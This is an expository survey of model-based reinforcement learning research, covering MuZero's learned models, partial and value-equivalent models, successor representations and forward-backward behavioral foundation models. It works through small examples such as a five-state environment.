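de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, examined agents small enough to plot. Their main environment was MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Its state is just a position and a velocity, and the latent state in the plotted agents had four numbers. The encodings formed a bent and stretched copy of the plane of positions and velocities, although the agent had trained only on reward and on targets derived from it. States that were few moves apart lay close together.

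They then plotted two latent paths for one successful episode. They made one by encoding every real state with h, and the other by encoding only the first state and using the dynamics function to generate the rest from the same actions. The paths ran through different regions of the latent space, which they saw repeatedly across experiments.

This mismatch need not make the predictions wrong, because f can assign the same value to two different vectors. In another test, de Vries and colleagues let the agents see the real state only once every few steps and rely on the dynamics function in between. All of the agents still solved MountainCar when they saw the real state every tenth step, although they had trained on three-step predictions. This test used a single run of each agent. The mismatch is still a drawback, because what f learns about the encoded states may not carry over to the predicted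 ones.

### How accurate the predictions are

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the prediction errors directly in three deterministic environments: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. For action sequences starting from states the agent visited, it compared the discounted rewards in the environment with those the model predicted. The comparison left out the value network, so all the error came from the model.

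When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the models' predictions were almost exact a few steps ahead, but the error grew with the horizon, even within the number of steps covered by training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

The researchers then evaluated every possible action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other environments. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for policies from its own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. A planner using such a model may find a better policy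 during search without identifying it as better.

To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search with and without the policy prior. In both versions they replaced the value network with random play inside the model so that the search could not use learned values.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1 million | 500,000 |
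| Search without the prior | Partly works | Fails | Fails |
| Search with the prior, compared with the prior alone | Better | Better | No better |

Even where search with the prior helped, it helped much less than the same search using the true environment instead of the model. In Cart Pole, the prior also kept the search near actions for which the model was more accurate. The prior, which mainly saves time in AlphaZero, therefore also protects MuZero's search from the model's mistakes.

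The setup was more demanding than MuZero's normal search. In Lunar Lander, random play ran for up to 128 steps in a model trained on ten-step sequences of mostly sensible actions. MuZero's search normally stops when it reaches a new node and estimates that node's value. The failures show that these models cannot replace the environment for an unguided planner, but they don't show that the models are useless to MuZero's own search.

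In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) asked why such inaccurate models still support strong play. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, together with a decoder network that turns latent states back into observations. The decoder had little effect on playing strength. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed close to the real ones even over long predictions, though some stones were blurred or wrong. In Atari, the decoded images stayed close for five steps, the length used in training, and then became much worse. Errors appeared first in small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout.

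One proposed explanation is that the search relies on averages of predicted values. In Go, the error of a single predicted value grew with the number of steps, but some predictions were too high and others too low, so the mean over 15 or 30 successive positions was much more accurate. In Pong, averaging made no difference because most errors had the same sign, but the errors stayed within a fixed range. Searching past the end of a game also did little harm. In Gomoku, the predicted values still matched the result about ten steps after the game ended.

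This explanation has two weaknesses. First, the decoder encouraged the latent states to represent the board, and ordinary MuZero has no decoder. Second, Guei and colleagues measured the averages along games the agents played, where He and colleagues had found the model most accurate. A search also considers moves the agent would rarely make, and averaging will not remove the error if the model consistently overrates one of them.

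### How much the search helps

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated three uses of MuZero's search: computing training targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions after training. They tested eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three simulated robots. They scaled scores so that an untrained policy was at 0% and full MuZero at 100%.

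A variant that looked only one step ahead, and only to compute targets, reached a median of 46.7%. Using the full search to compute targets raised the median to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised the median to 66.7%. Some of these gains may come from training the model over several steps, which the one-step variant did not do. After training, search made little difference in most tasks. The main exceptions were Acrobot (a two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing up) and Go. Search depth mattered less than one might expect, and a two-step search did surprisingly well even in Go.

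Based on their results, He and colleagues conjectured that MuZero's model is useful mainly as a richer way to represent values and policies. On this view, running the dynamics function for several steps is like adding layers to a network, which would help even if the intermediate vectors predicted nothing a planner could use. Several findings are consistent with this conjecture. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' Atari tests, the trained agent played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network, and its scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations. In Guei and colleagues' agents, scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search grew to thousands of simulations.

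The results in Go are hard to reconcile with the conjecture. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, then tested it with up to 10 seconds. Its play kept improving and matched that of AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. Guei and colleagues also found that more simulations made their Go and Gomoku agents stronger. If the model were only extra network capacity, searching it for a hundred times longer should not help that much.

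The agents that He and colleagues trained also scored substantially higher with MuZero's normal search than with the policy network alone, in all three environments and throughout training. He and colleagues note that the value network may account for part of this gain. Hamrick and colleagues' results also suggest that when a policy network plays well without search, it may do so because of the searches used to train it. The conjecture is therefore most plausible for trained agents in games like Breakout, and least plausible for board games and for the training process.

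Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network the same size as MuZero's on Ms. Pacman, using Q-learning without search. It learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. This shows that the combination of model and search helps, but not how much each contributes.

### Chance events

All these tests used games or control tasks with little or no randomness. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) proved in *λ-models* that in environments with chance events, an agent can learn the wrong value function from the value part of MuZero's loss, even if its model is a perfect copy of the environment.

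The problem arises because the model and the environment draw their random outcomes separately. Suppose the five-state environment has a third action in state 1, toss, which leads to end 4 or end 5 with equal probability, and the model reproduces this exactly. In half of the training examples in which the model lands in end 4, the real episode went to end 5, so the loss compares the model's value with a target of 8 instead of 10. The prediction that minimizes the squared error is therefore 9 for both ends. The average is right, but the agent can no longer tell which end is better. The k = 0 term, which compares each real state with its own return, partly restores the difference between the two values.

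Voelcker and colleagues tested the practical effect by adding increasing amounts of noise to the actions of a simulated human figure that has to run. They compared MuZero's loss with Farahmand's iterative value-aware loss, which updates the model but not the value function. Both agents coped with a little noise. At the highest noise level, the agent with MuZero's loss did no better than a baseline without any value-aware loss, while the other agent's performance fell less.

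Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, narrowed the claim to models that sample random outcomes. A deterministic model, like the original MuZero's, can avoid the bias even in a random environment, because it can map toss to a separate latent state with value 9 without changing the two ends. The agents in the 2023 noise test appear to have had deterministic models too, so the bias may not fully explain their losses.

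For models that do sample, the 2025 paper identifies a second bias, in the model itself. With one sample from the model per training example, the expected loss is

(mean value in the model − real value)² + variance of the value in the model.

The variance term penalizes a model for being random, even when the environment is random too. For toss, the perfect model's values are 10 and 8, with a variance of 1. A model in which toss always leads to room 2, which is worth 9, has the same mean and no variance, so its loss is lower.

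The correction is to draw at least two samples from the model, estimate the variance and subtract it. This corrects the model but not the values of individual states, because the corrected loss still constrains only their average. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary temporal-difference loss for the value function. Antonoglou and colleagues (2022) had earlier extended MuZero to stochastic environments by changing the model and the search, but they kept the biased loss.

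A deterministic model can undervalue situations in which the agent can react to chance. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two doors hides a reward of 10, and the agent sees the coin before it chooses. The deterministic model has only one latent state for "after the toss". If the training data come from random choices, the model learns an average reward of 5 for each door. A search that looks past the toss then expects 5, although the agent can always get 10 by using the coin to choose. Voelcker and colleagues' proof that deterministic models suffice covers only a single step, and in their experiments stochastic models performed better in some environments.

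### Training latent states to match later observations

De Vries and colleagues proposed two remedies for the mismatch between encoded and predicted states. One is a consistency loss, the squared distance between each predicted latent state and the encoding of the observation that actually followed. The other is a decoder trained to reconstruct that observation from the predicted state. In MountainCar, both made MuZero learn faster, the consistency loss more than the decoder, but all versions ended up performing equally well. The agent that still solved the task with a real observation only every 200 steps was also trained with a consistency loss. In CartPole, neither remedy helped. They suggest that this is because CartPole gives a reward at every step, while MountainCar gives one only at the goal. When rewards are rare, observations provide useful additional training signal.

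EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues published later in 2021, added a consistency loss to MuZero to learn Atari games from limited data. It used a method from image recognition that trains two encodings to point in the same direction, rather than minimizing the squared distance between them. TD-MPC (2022) and its successors used a similar loss to control simulated robots. Voelcker and colleagues (2023) found that in harder control tasks, agents with Farahmand's loss failed to learn at all without a consistency loss. In two of their three control tasks, agents trained with the consistency loss and reward prediction did about as well as agents that also had a value-aware loss. Value-aware training clearly helped only in the third task, which involved a running human figure.

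However, a consistency loss doesn't always improve playing strength. Guei and colleagues trained agents with and without one, at several decoder strengths, and found no clear trend in either Go or Breakout. In Breakout, the loss did make the decoded images markedly clearer, so the latent states contained more information about the scene.

A consistency loss imposes a stricter requirement than value equivalence. If the environment is deterministic, the model's rewards are correct, and every predicted latent state equals the encoding of the state that follows, then the model gives correct Bellman updates for every function of the latent state. Value equivalence for the agent's own policy might require correct updates for only one function. If the encoder also maps each state to a different vector, the model determines every transition.

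But the consistency loss doesn't force the encoder to distinguish all states. For the robot in the corridor, an encoder that discarded the picture on the television would satisfy the loss perfectly, because the model would no longer have to predict the picture. An encoder that gave every state the same vector would satisfy it too. The reward, value and policy losses rule out that extreme, but they only require the encoder to keep the information needed to predict rewards, values and policies. A decoder's reconstruction loss, by contrast, penalizes the model for losing the picture.

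The guarantee is weaker still in a random environment. A deterministic model trained on squared distance predicts the average of the possible next encodings, so its updates are correct only for functions linear in the latent state. For toss, the predicted vector would lie halfway between the encodings of end 4 and end 5. The model could predict the right value for the action, but its next latent state would not correspond to any state the agent can reach.

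## Partial models: predicting some things and not others

MuZero's model predicts only rewards, values and policies, but it does so for every situation and every action. Other agents learn models that make no prediction in some cases. A model can be partial in four ways. It can leave out features of the environment, such as the picture on the television in the robot's corridor. It can cover only some states or only some actions. It can also predict over only some time spans. For example, it might predict where the robot will be when it reaches the next door, but not where it will be after each turn of its wheels. Many models are partial in more than one way.

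### Leaving out features

Alver and Precup (2023), in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, use an environment called Squirrel's World. A squirrel has to cross a row of 16 cells to reach a nut worth 10, while a hawk five times as fast flies back and forth nearby. Bushes in some cells offer shelter. The full state has six features: the squirrel's position, the hawk's position, the hawk's direction, a cloud's position, the wind and the weather. Only the first three matter for reaching the nut.

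Alver and Precup call a partial model value equivalent if every policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. This requirement is weaker than those of Grimm and colleagues, which compare the values themselves. The model is minimal if it contains only the features needed to meet this requirement. For the squirrel, that leaves 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 states. Adding one irrelevant feature with 16 possible values would multiply the number of states by 16 and the work in each sweep of value iteration by 256, because a sweep covers every pair of states.

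Choosing the right features matters more than having many. In Alver and Precup's tests, a model with four features (the squirrel, the hawk's position, the cloud and the wind) led to worse policies because it lacked the hawk's direction. The minimal model had only three features but led to policies as good as the full model's. It also gave better plans than the full model when the researchers estimated the transition probabilities from only 3 to 20 samples per state and action. With a smaller model, estimation errors are less likely to make a bad policy look like the best one.

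The researchers built those models by hand. To get a neural network to find the relevant features itself, they made two changes to an ordinary model-based agent. They trained the encoder only through the value estimates, not the model's predictions, and they trained the agent in several environments that differed only in irrelevant details. They tested the agents in a grid world where the agent crosses one room while colored balls move around in another. The ordinary agent, trained with blue balls, failed completely when the balls were removed, while the agent with both changes still reached the goal. The modified agent also stayed close to optimal when it searched 80 steps ahead instead of 20, while the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply. However, the modified agent had trained in four environments and the ordinary agent in one, so some of the advantage may come from more varied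 data. An agent with only the first change performed between the two.

Dropping irrelevant features doesn't always make a model simple. Talvitie and Singh (2014), in *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model*, give the example of Three Card Monte, in which a dealer shows the player an ace among three cards, turns the cards face down and repeatedly swaps two of them. Even a model that ignores the surrounding street and predicts only the cards has to predict the dealer's next swap. Talvitie and Singh's model instead takes the swaps as input. It has three states, one for each position of the ace, and it updates its state after each swap the agent sees. This is enough to find the ace when the swapping stops. But the agent cannot use the model to simulate the rest of the game, because the model doesn't predict the next swap.

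### Covering only some states

*Simple Local Models for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Talvitie and Singh, 2008) introduced local models, which make "only certain predictions in only certain situations", and showed how to combine several of them into a more detailed model.

A planner that uses a single local model needs another source of information at the edge of the region the model covers. In the five-state environment, suppose the model covers only state 1 and predicts that left leads to room 2 and right to room 3. The agent can't compare the two actions without values for the rooms. If it has stored the values 9 and 7.2, it correctly computes 8.1 for left and 6.48 for right. But if the reward at end 4 changes, the model can't correct the stored value of 9.

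### Covering only some actions

In *What can I do here?*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) restrict the model to actions that have roughly their intended effect. The designer gives each action an intent, which is the distribution over next states that the action is supposed to produce. For "move left" in a grid, the intent is to arrive one cell to the left. A state-action pair is an affordance if the real distribution over next states is within ε of the intent, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Moving left is an affordance except in cells with a wall immediately to the left. The agent learns transitions only for affordances, and its planner treats all other actions as impossible.

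The restriction involves a trade-off. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

2R_max / (1 − γ)² × [ 2γε + √( ln(2|AF||Π| / δ) / 2n ) ].

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |AF| is the number of affordances, |Π| is the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal given those affordances, and n is the amount of data. A tolerant ε admits many pairs, which raises both terms. Making ε stricter lowers the bound but can exclude actions the agent needs. In a maze with unreliable actions, agents with 25 to 200 training trajectories did best with affordance sets of intermediate size, and larger sets were better with more data.

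A model that skips the difficult cases can also be more accurate on the rest. In another experiment, the agent moved around a box divided by a wall. The researchers trained five ordinary models and five that each learned alongside a classifier for affordances, then tested them next to the wall on moves larger than any in the training data. For a move away from the wall, all five models trained with a classifier predicted well, but only one of the ordinary models did. For a move into the wall, the ordinary models could predict that the agent would pass through it. The agents with classifiers never queried their models for this move, because the classifier had ruled it out. Their models only had to learn that the new position is the old one plus the displacement and some noise.

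The planner depends heavily on the classifier being right. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, gave a simulated robot arm a perfect model for stacking three blocks and varied only the accuracy of the affordances. With a limited search budget, wrong affordances made the search fail badly. In the main experiments, language models selected the affordances and predicted the outcomes of actions. Searching with partial models involved fewer branches and earned higher rewards than searching with full models.

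### Predicting over longer time spans

An option is a course of action with its own policy and its own rule for when to stop, such as "drive to the passenger". An option's model predicts the discounted reward along the way and a discounted probability for each state in which the option might end:

p(s′ | s, o) = Σ_k γᵏ Pr(o ends in s′ after k steps).

In the five-state environment, the option "go left and continue to the end" takes the agent from state 1 to state 4 in two steps, so its discounted probability is 0.9² = 0.81. The option's value is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The planner computes this in one step instead of two, using a model that doesn't include state 2.

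In *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) combined options with affordances in a simulated taxi that has to take a passenger to a destination. The task has 500 states and 75 options (going to, picking up at or dropping off at each of 25 squares), giving 37,500 state-option pairs. Removing the options that only drive somewhere left 25,000 pairs and made no significant difference. Keeping only pickups and drop-offs at the four designated stops left 4,000, and the agent then needed much less experience to learn a useful model. Applying the same restriction only during planning did not help, because the quality of the model was the limiting factor. A classifier trained alongside the model reduced the set to 2,000 pairs, but the designers still had to specify the intents.

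### How much a model can merge

A model that leaves out a feature treats states that differ only in that feature as the same state. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, ordered such groupings by how much information they preserve. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes three of their levels. One preserves rewards and transitions, another preserves action values, and the third preserves only the chosen action.

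The strictest level is model-irrelevance, which *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) identifies with an older concept, bisimulation. Two states s and s′ may share a group only if, for every action a and every group C,

R(s, a) = R(s′, a) and Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s, a) = Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s′, a).

States that differ only in the television picture, with the robot in the same position, meet this condition. The merged model gives the right value for every policy that treats grouped states alike. It also remains correct if the rewards change, as long as states in the same group still have the same rewards.

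The next level, Q*-irrelevance, groups states that have the same optimal action values. Suppose the five-state environment had another ending, end 6, with a reward of 9. Room 2 is also worth 9, so the two could share a group, even though end 6 gives its reward immediately and room 2 leads to end 4. If half the data come from each, the merged state has an average reward of 4.5 and a 50% chance of leading to end 4, so its value is 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 9. Other proportions would give the same result, because any weighted average of equal action values is that same value. Planning therefore still finds the best policy for the current rewards. But if the reward at end 4 fell to zero, the merged state would be worth 4.5, although room 2 would be worth 0 and end 6 would still be worth 9.

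The loosest level, π*-irrelevance, groups states that share an optimal action. In the five-state environment, left is an optimal action everywhere, since both actions have the same effect outside state 1. All five states can therefore form a single group. This grouping is enough to store the best policy, but planning with it cannot find that policy, because left and right have the same average reward and the same chance of ending the episode in the resulting model.

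Any grouping of states allowed at one level is also allowed at every looser level. States with the same rewards and transitions have the same optimal action values, and states with the same optimal action values have the same best action.

Proper value equivalence has no exact place in this order. When it covers all deterministic policies, it requires less than bisimulation, because transitions can be wrong, and more than π*-irrelevance, because planning still finds an optimal policy. But it doesn't guarantee correct optimal action values. In the earlier model without movement, left in state 1 earns 0.81 per step and right earns 0.648. Going right once and left afterwards is therefore worth 0.648 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.94 in the model, but the true value of going right is 6.48. Q*-irrelevance preserves this true value, but need not preserve the values of policies that act badly later.

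### When the missing information affected the agent's behavior

Leaving something out of a model can also distort its remaining predictions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an agent that visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The agent's model predicts the reward from the sequence of actions, without taking into account which bear the agent met.

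Hugging whichever bear appears would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average. However, the agent that produced the training data could see the bear. Suppose it hugged 90% of teddy bears and 10% of grizzlies. Then 90% of the hugs in the data involved teddy bears, and the model learns to predict a reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 for hugging. More data of the same kind won't correct this error, and the error grows as the agent gets better at avoiding grizzlies. If the agent hugged only teddy bears, the model would predict a reward of 1.

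The error can lead to a bad choice once the agent has an alternative. Suppose it can stay home for a reward of 0.6. No policy earns more than 0.5 in the forest, so it should stay home, but a planner that predicts 0.85 will choose the forest. Rezende and colleagues note that a medical model could similarly learn that leaving the hospital makes patients more likely to be healthy.

This happens only if the agent's behavior depended on something the model leaves out and that same thing affects what the model predicts. A robot that turns left whenever the television shows football can still learn a correct model of the corridor, because the picture doesn't affect where a given action takes it. The two bears, by contrast, call for different actions, so even π*-irrelevance would keep them separate.

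MuZero's model also receives only actions after the first encoding, so it has the same flaw in environments with chance events. This flaw can't explain the errors that He and colleagues measured for policies that differed from the agent's own, because their environments were deterministic. In Rezende and colleagues' tests, MuZero's search still worked surprisingly well, partly because its value estimate immediately after "visit the forest" is an average over both bears and is therefore correct.

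Collecting data with random actions would remove the bias, but in a complex environment a random agent takes far too long to reach interesting states. Rezende and colleagues instead add one variable to the model: the action the agent intended before random exploration possibly replaced it. The model learns to predict this intention, and then the reward given both the intention and the action actually taken. If the 90% and 10% above describe the agent's intentions, the model learns these rewards:

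| | Hug | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent intended to hug | 0.85 | 0 |
| Agent intended to run | −0.35 | 0 |

Once the intention is known, only chance determines whether exploration changed the action, so the action carries no further information about the bear. Each intention occurs half the time, so the model now predicts 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25 for always hugging, which is correct. The planner can do better by hugging only when the agent would have intended to, which yields 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. That is still less than 0.6, so the agent stays home.

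The correction also helped in larger environments. In a small version of Pac-Man, search with the uncorrected model earned visibly less reward than search with the corrected one. In a three-dimensional maze with food randomly on the left or right, the corrected model predicted food about half the time, while the uncorrected one predicted it too often. Later in training, when the agent had almost stopped exploring, the corrected model also predicted food too often. The corrected model needs examples of each action with each intention, so the agent has to keep exploring.

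The corrected model can evaluate only plans that depend on the starting state, the actions and the intentions. So it misses the policy worth 0.5, which reacts to the bear itself, until the agent's behavior improves and the model trains on the new data. The correction also protects only against changes in the agent's policy. If more grizzlies moved into the forest, the model would be as outdated as any other.

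## The successor representation: storing expected future visits

The successor representation is a table that gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted number of future visits to every state under the agent's policy. Like an option's model, it skips the individual steps, but it covers the agent's whole future rather than only where a course of action will end. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* to help value learners generalize, on the principle that two states are alike if similar states follow them. Distance on a map can be a poor guide to this similarity, because an agent may take a long time to travel between neighboring squares separated by a wall.

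### From visits to values

For a policy π, the entry for states s and s′ is

M_π(s, s′) = E[ Σ_{t≥0} γᵗ 1(s_t = s′) | s₀ = s ],

where 1(s_t = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The sum starts at t = 0, so the current state counts as a full visit. A visit three steps from now counts as γ³.

In the five-state environment, an agent that goes left is in state 1 now, in room 2 after one step and in end 4 after two. The rows for the two actions in state 1 are

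left: (1, 0.9, 0, 0.81, 0)

right: (1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.81).

The row for room 2 is (0, 1, 0, 0.9, 0), the row for room 3 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.9), and the row for each end has a 1 for that end and 0s elsewhere.

To get values, the agent multiplies the expected visits by the rewards and adds up the results:

V_π(s) = Σ_s′ M_π(s, s′) r_π(s′).

Here r_π(s′) is the expected immediate reward in s′, averaged over the policy's actions. The rewards in the example are (0, 0, 0, 10, 8), so left is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and right is worth 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, the same values as before.

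The agent needs a separate row for each action to choose between actions without a transition model. With 1,000 states and four actions, it stores four million numbers, as many as a full transition model and a thousand times as many as Q-learning. But it can evaluate an action with one multiplication per state, without searching through possible futures.

Some papers, such as *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), start counting at the next state instead of the current one, which changes the row for left to (0, 1, 0, 0.9, 0).

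### Learning the table

Expected visits follow the same one-step pattern as values. The row for a state is one visit to that state plus γ times the row for the state that follows. After a step from s to s′, a temporal-difference learner therefore applies the update

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [ 1_s + γ M(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ],

where 1_s is a row with a 1 for state s and zeros elsewhere. After the last step of an episode, the term for the next state is zero.

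This rule doesn't use rewards, but each column of the table is a value function for an environment with a reward of 1 in that column's state and no other rewards. The four value functions used earlier to find where left leads were columns of this table for the policy of always going left. Learning is no faster than with Q-learning. If the table starts with all zeros and α = 1, the agent needs three trips to the left to complete the row for left.

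An agent that knows the transition probabilities can calculate the table directly. Let P be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, with rows of zeros for the ends, where the episode stops. The probabilities for t steps ahead are then the entries of Pᵗ, so

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the matrix version of the geometric series 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x). In the example the series stops after three terms, because every episode is over by then.

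### New rewards and old policies

When a reward changes, the agent has to correct only its estimate of that reward. If the reward at end 5 rises from 8 to 12, the value of right becomes 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, and the agent goes right the next time it is in state 1. A Q-learning agent would have to walk the route again first.

The expected visits depend on the policy the agent followed while learning them. This is not a problem in the five-state environment, where the agent has only one real choice. But suppose room 3 had a second door, leading to an empty end 6, and the agent learned its table while always taking the door to end 5. The row for right then has a 0 for end 6. If a reward of 20 appears there, going right and through the second door is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. The table still gives 6.48 for right, because it was learned under a policy that never used the second door. So the agent goes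 left for 8.1, even though it knows about the new reward.

### Successor features

One remedy is to store predictions for several policies. This multiplies the storage, which is already large, so Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, first made the predictions smaller. They describe each step by a short list of features φ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, φ · w. The successor features ψ_π(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of these features after action a in state s, and

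Q_π(s, a) = ψ_π(s, a) · w.

The agent learns ψ with the same temporal-difference rule as before, with φ in place of 1_s. If there is one feature for each state, successor features are the successor representation. In the original five-state environment, two features are enough, one for being in end 4 and one for being in end 5. Left has the successor features (0.81, 0), right has (0, 0.81), and the weights are 10 and 8. But an agent with only these two features could not represent a reward in room 2.

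Suppose the agent has stored successor features for policies it learned on earlier tasks. Given the weights for a new task, it calculates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value overall:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i Q_i(s, a).

Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. If one of the stored policies uses the second door in room 3, the agent finds the value 16.2 and goes right. The agent can also rely on different policies in different states, so it may do better than any single stored policy. If all the stored values are within ε of their true values, it does at most 2ε / (1 − γ) worse than the best of those policies.

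A second theorem compares the agent with the optimal policy for the new task. The loss is at most

2 / (1 − γ) × ( φ_max min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε ),

where φ_max is the largest length of a feature vector and w_j are the weights of the earlier tasks. An agent should therefore do well on a task that closely resembles an old one, but the bound is loose. When the rewards at the two ends change from (10, 8) to (10, 12), it allows a loss of 80, although no policy earns more than 9.72 from state 1.

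Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a building with four rooms, where the agent picked up or avoided three classes of objects on its way to a goal. The rewards for the objects changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. In a second test, an agent controlling a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8. However, the researchers had given the agent the distances to all 12 targets as features, so it did not have to discover what the unfamiliar tasks would depend on.

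### One representation for all rewards

Both the features and the stored policies limit which new rewards such an agent can handle. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning the features and a continuous family of policies together. Their forward-backward representation consists of two functions, F(s, a, z) and B(s, a), each of which returns a vector of d numbers. The vector z, also of length d, labels a policy. Training aims for two properties:

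M_{π_z}(s, a, s′, a′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

π_z(s) = argmax_a F(s, a, z) · z.

Here M counts visits to pairs of states and actions, and ρ is the share of each pair in the training data. The agent learns from transitions without rewards, drawing values of z at random and applying a temporal-difference rule for expected visits. When someone later supplies a reward function r, the agent averages reward times B over the data,

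z_r = E_ρ[ r(s, a) B(s, a) ],

and follows the policy with that label.

This works because multiplying the expected visits by the new rewards gives a policy's action values. For any z, the action values of π_z under r are F(s, a, z) · z_r. When z = z_r, they are F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, and the policy chooses the action that maximizes this value in every state. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own action values is optimal. Touati and Ollivier describe the result as "akin to a model of the environment", although it never generates a sequence of states.

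The representation can also be partial. If rewards depend only on certain features, B needs only those features as input, while F still takes the full state. For the Atari game Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier trained B on the agent's position alone.

With a finite d, some rewards are lost. If a reward function is uncorrelated with every component of B, z_r is zero, and the agent acts as if there were no reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is 10 in the five-state environment and infinite if states are continuous. With a smaller d, the error in the optimal action values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Results in practice can still be good because the rewards people care about may be among those that B represents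 well. Touati and Ollivier found that a d of about 100 was enough for navigation.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the usual proof that repeated Bellman updates converge does not apply to this training, because the policies and F depend on each other. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns expected visits only for the policy that collected the data and then picks the best action for each new reward. In small test environments, its errors were 100,000 times smaller than those of the original method, and across ten control domains it performed 24% better on new rewards on average.

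This brings back the dependence on one policy. Suppose the data come from random actions, the second door in room 3 leads to a reward of 11, and the other ends still have rewards of 10 and 8. The right side is worth 0.81 × 11 = 8.91 to an agent that picks the correct door. Its average value over both doors is 0.405 × (8 + 11) = 7.70, less than the 8.1 for left, so even a perfectly trained agent makes the wrong choice. The experiments suggest that stable learning can matter more than the lost guarantee.

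### Descendants on robots

Agents of this type are now called behavioral foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such a model as an agent that trains without rewards in a fixed environment and can then output approximately optimal policies for many reward functions, with no extra learning or planning.

A complex body rarely makes useful movements when it explores without a goal. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) therefore introduced FB-CPR, which keeps the policies of a simulated humanoid close to recorded motions. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to a real Unitree G1 robot with 29 joints. A single model, trained in simulation, made the robot sit, crouch, walk at a given speed or raise its arms, depending only on the reward function. Adding two reward functions together made it walk backwards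 with its arms raised. To make the robot reach a target pose, the researchers set z to B of that pose.

New rewards were the hardest kind of task for this robot. In simulation, the version built for the real robot earned 26% less on reward tasks than an idealized version with full information about the robot's state, but did only 2% worse at following motions. A few estimates of z for the same reward led to very poor behavior, perhaps because the researchers calculated z from a small random sample of states. In another *BFM-Zero* test, the robot stood on one leg with a 4 kg weight attached to its torso. With the original z, it lost its balance within five seconds. After a search for a better z, with the networks unchanged, it stood for more than 15 seconds. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports gains of 10–40% from similar searches, after a few tens of episodes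 on the new task.

Variation in the environment during training causes a different problem. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained a forward-backward agent on mazes whose doors were in different places. The agent averaged the expected visits over the layouts, so its policy was suboptimal in every one. They added a network that takes a short sequence of steps from the current maze and passes a summary to F. This raised returns to as much as twice those of the other methods, including in layouts the agent had not trained on, but the agent needs those first steps to identify its surroundings.

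Two papers from 2026 suggest that parts of this approach may be unnecessary. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) learns the features by predicting the next latent state, much like the consistency loss in MuZero's successors. It adds a penalty that keeps different states from sharing the same features, and the resulting agents are competitive with those that learn features from expected visits. *ABI* (2026) learns one representation from each reward-free dataset and uses it to select or adjust the actions that existing policies propose, so it needs no new policy.

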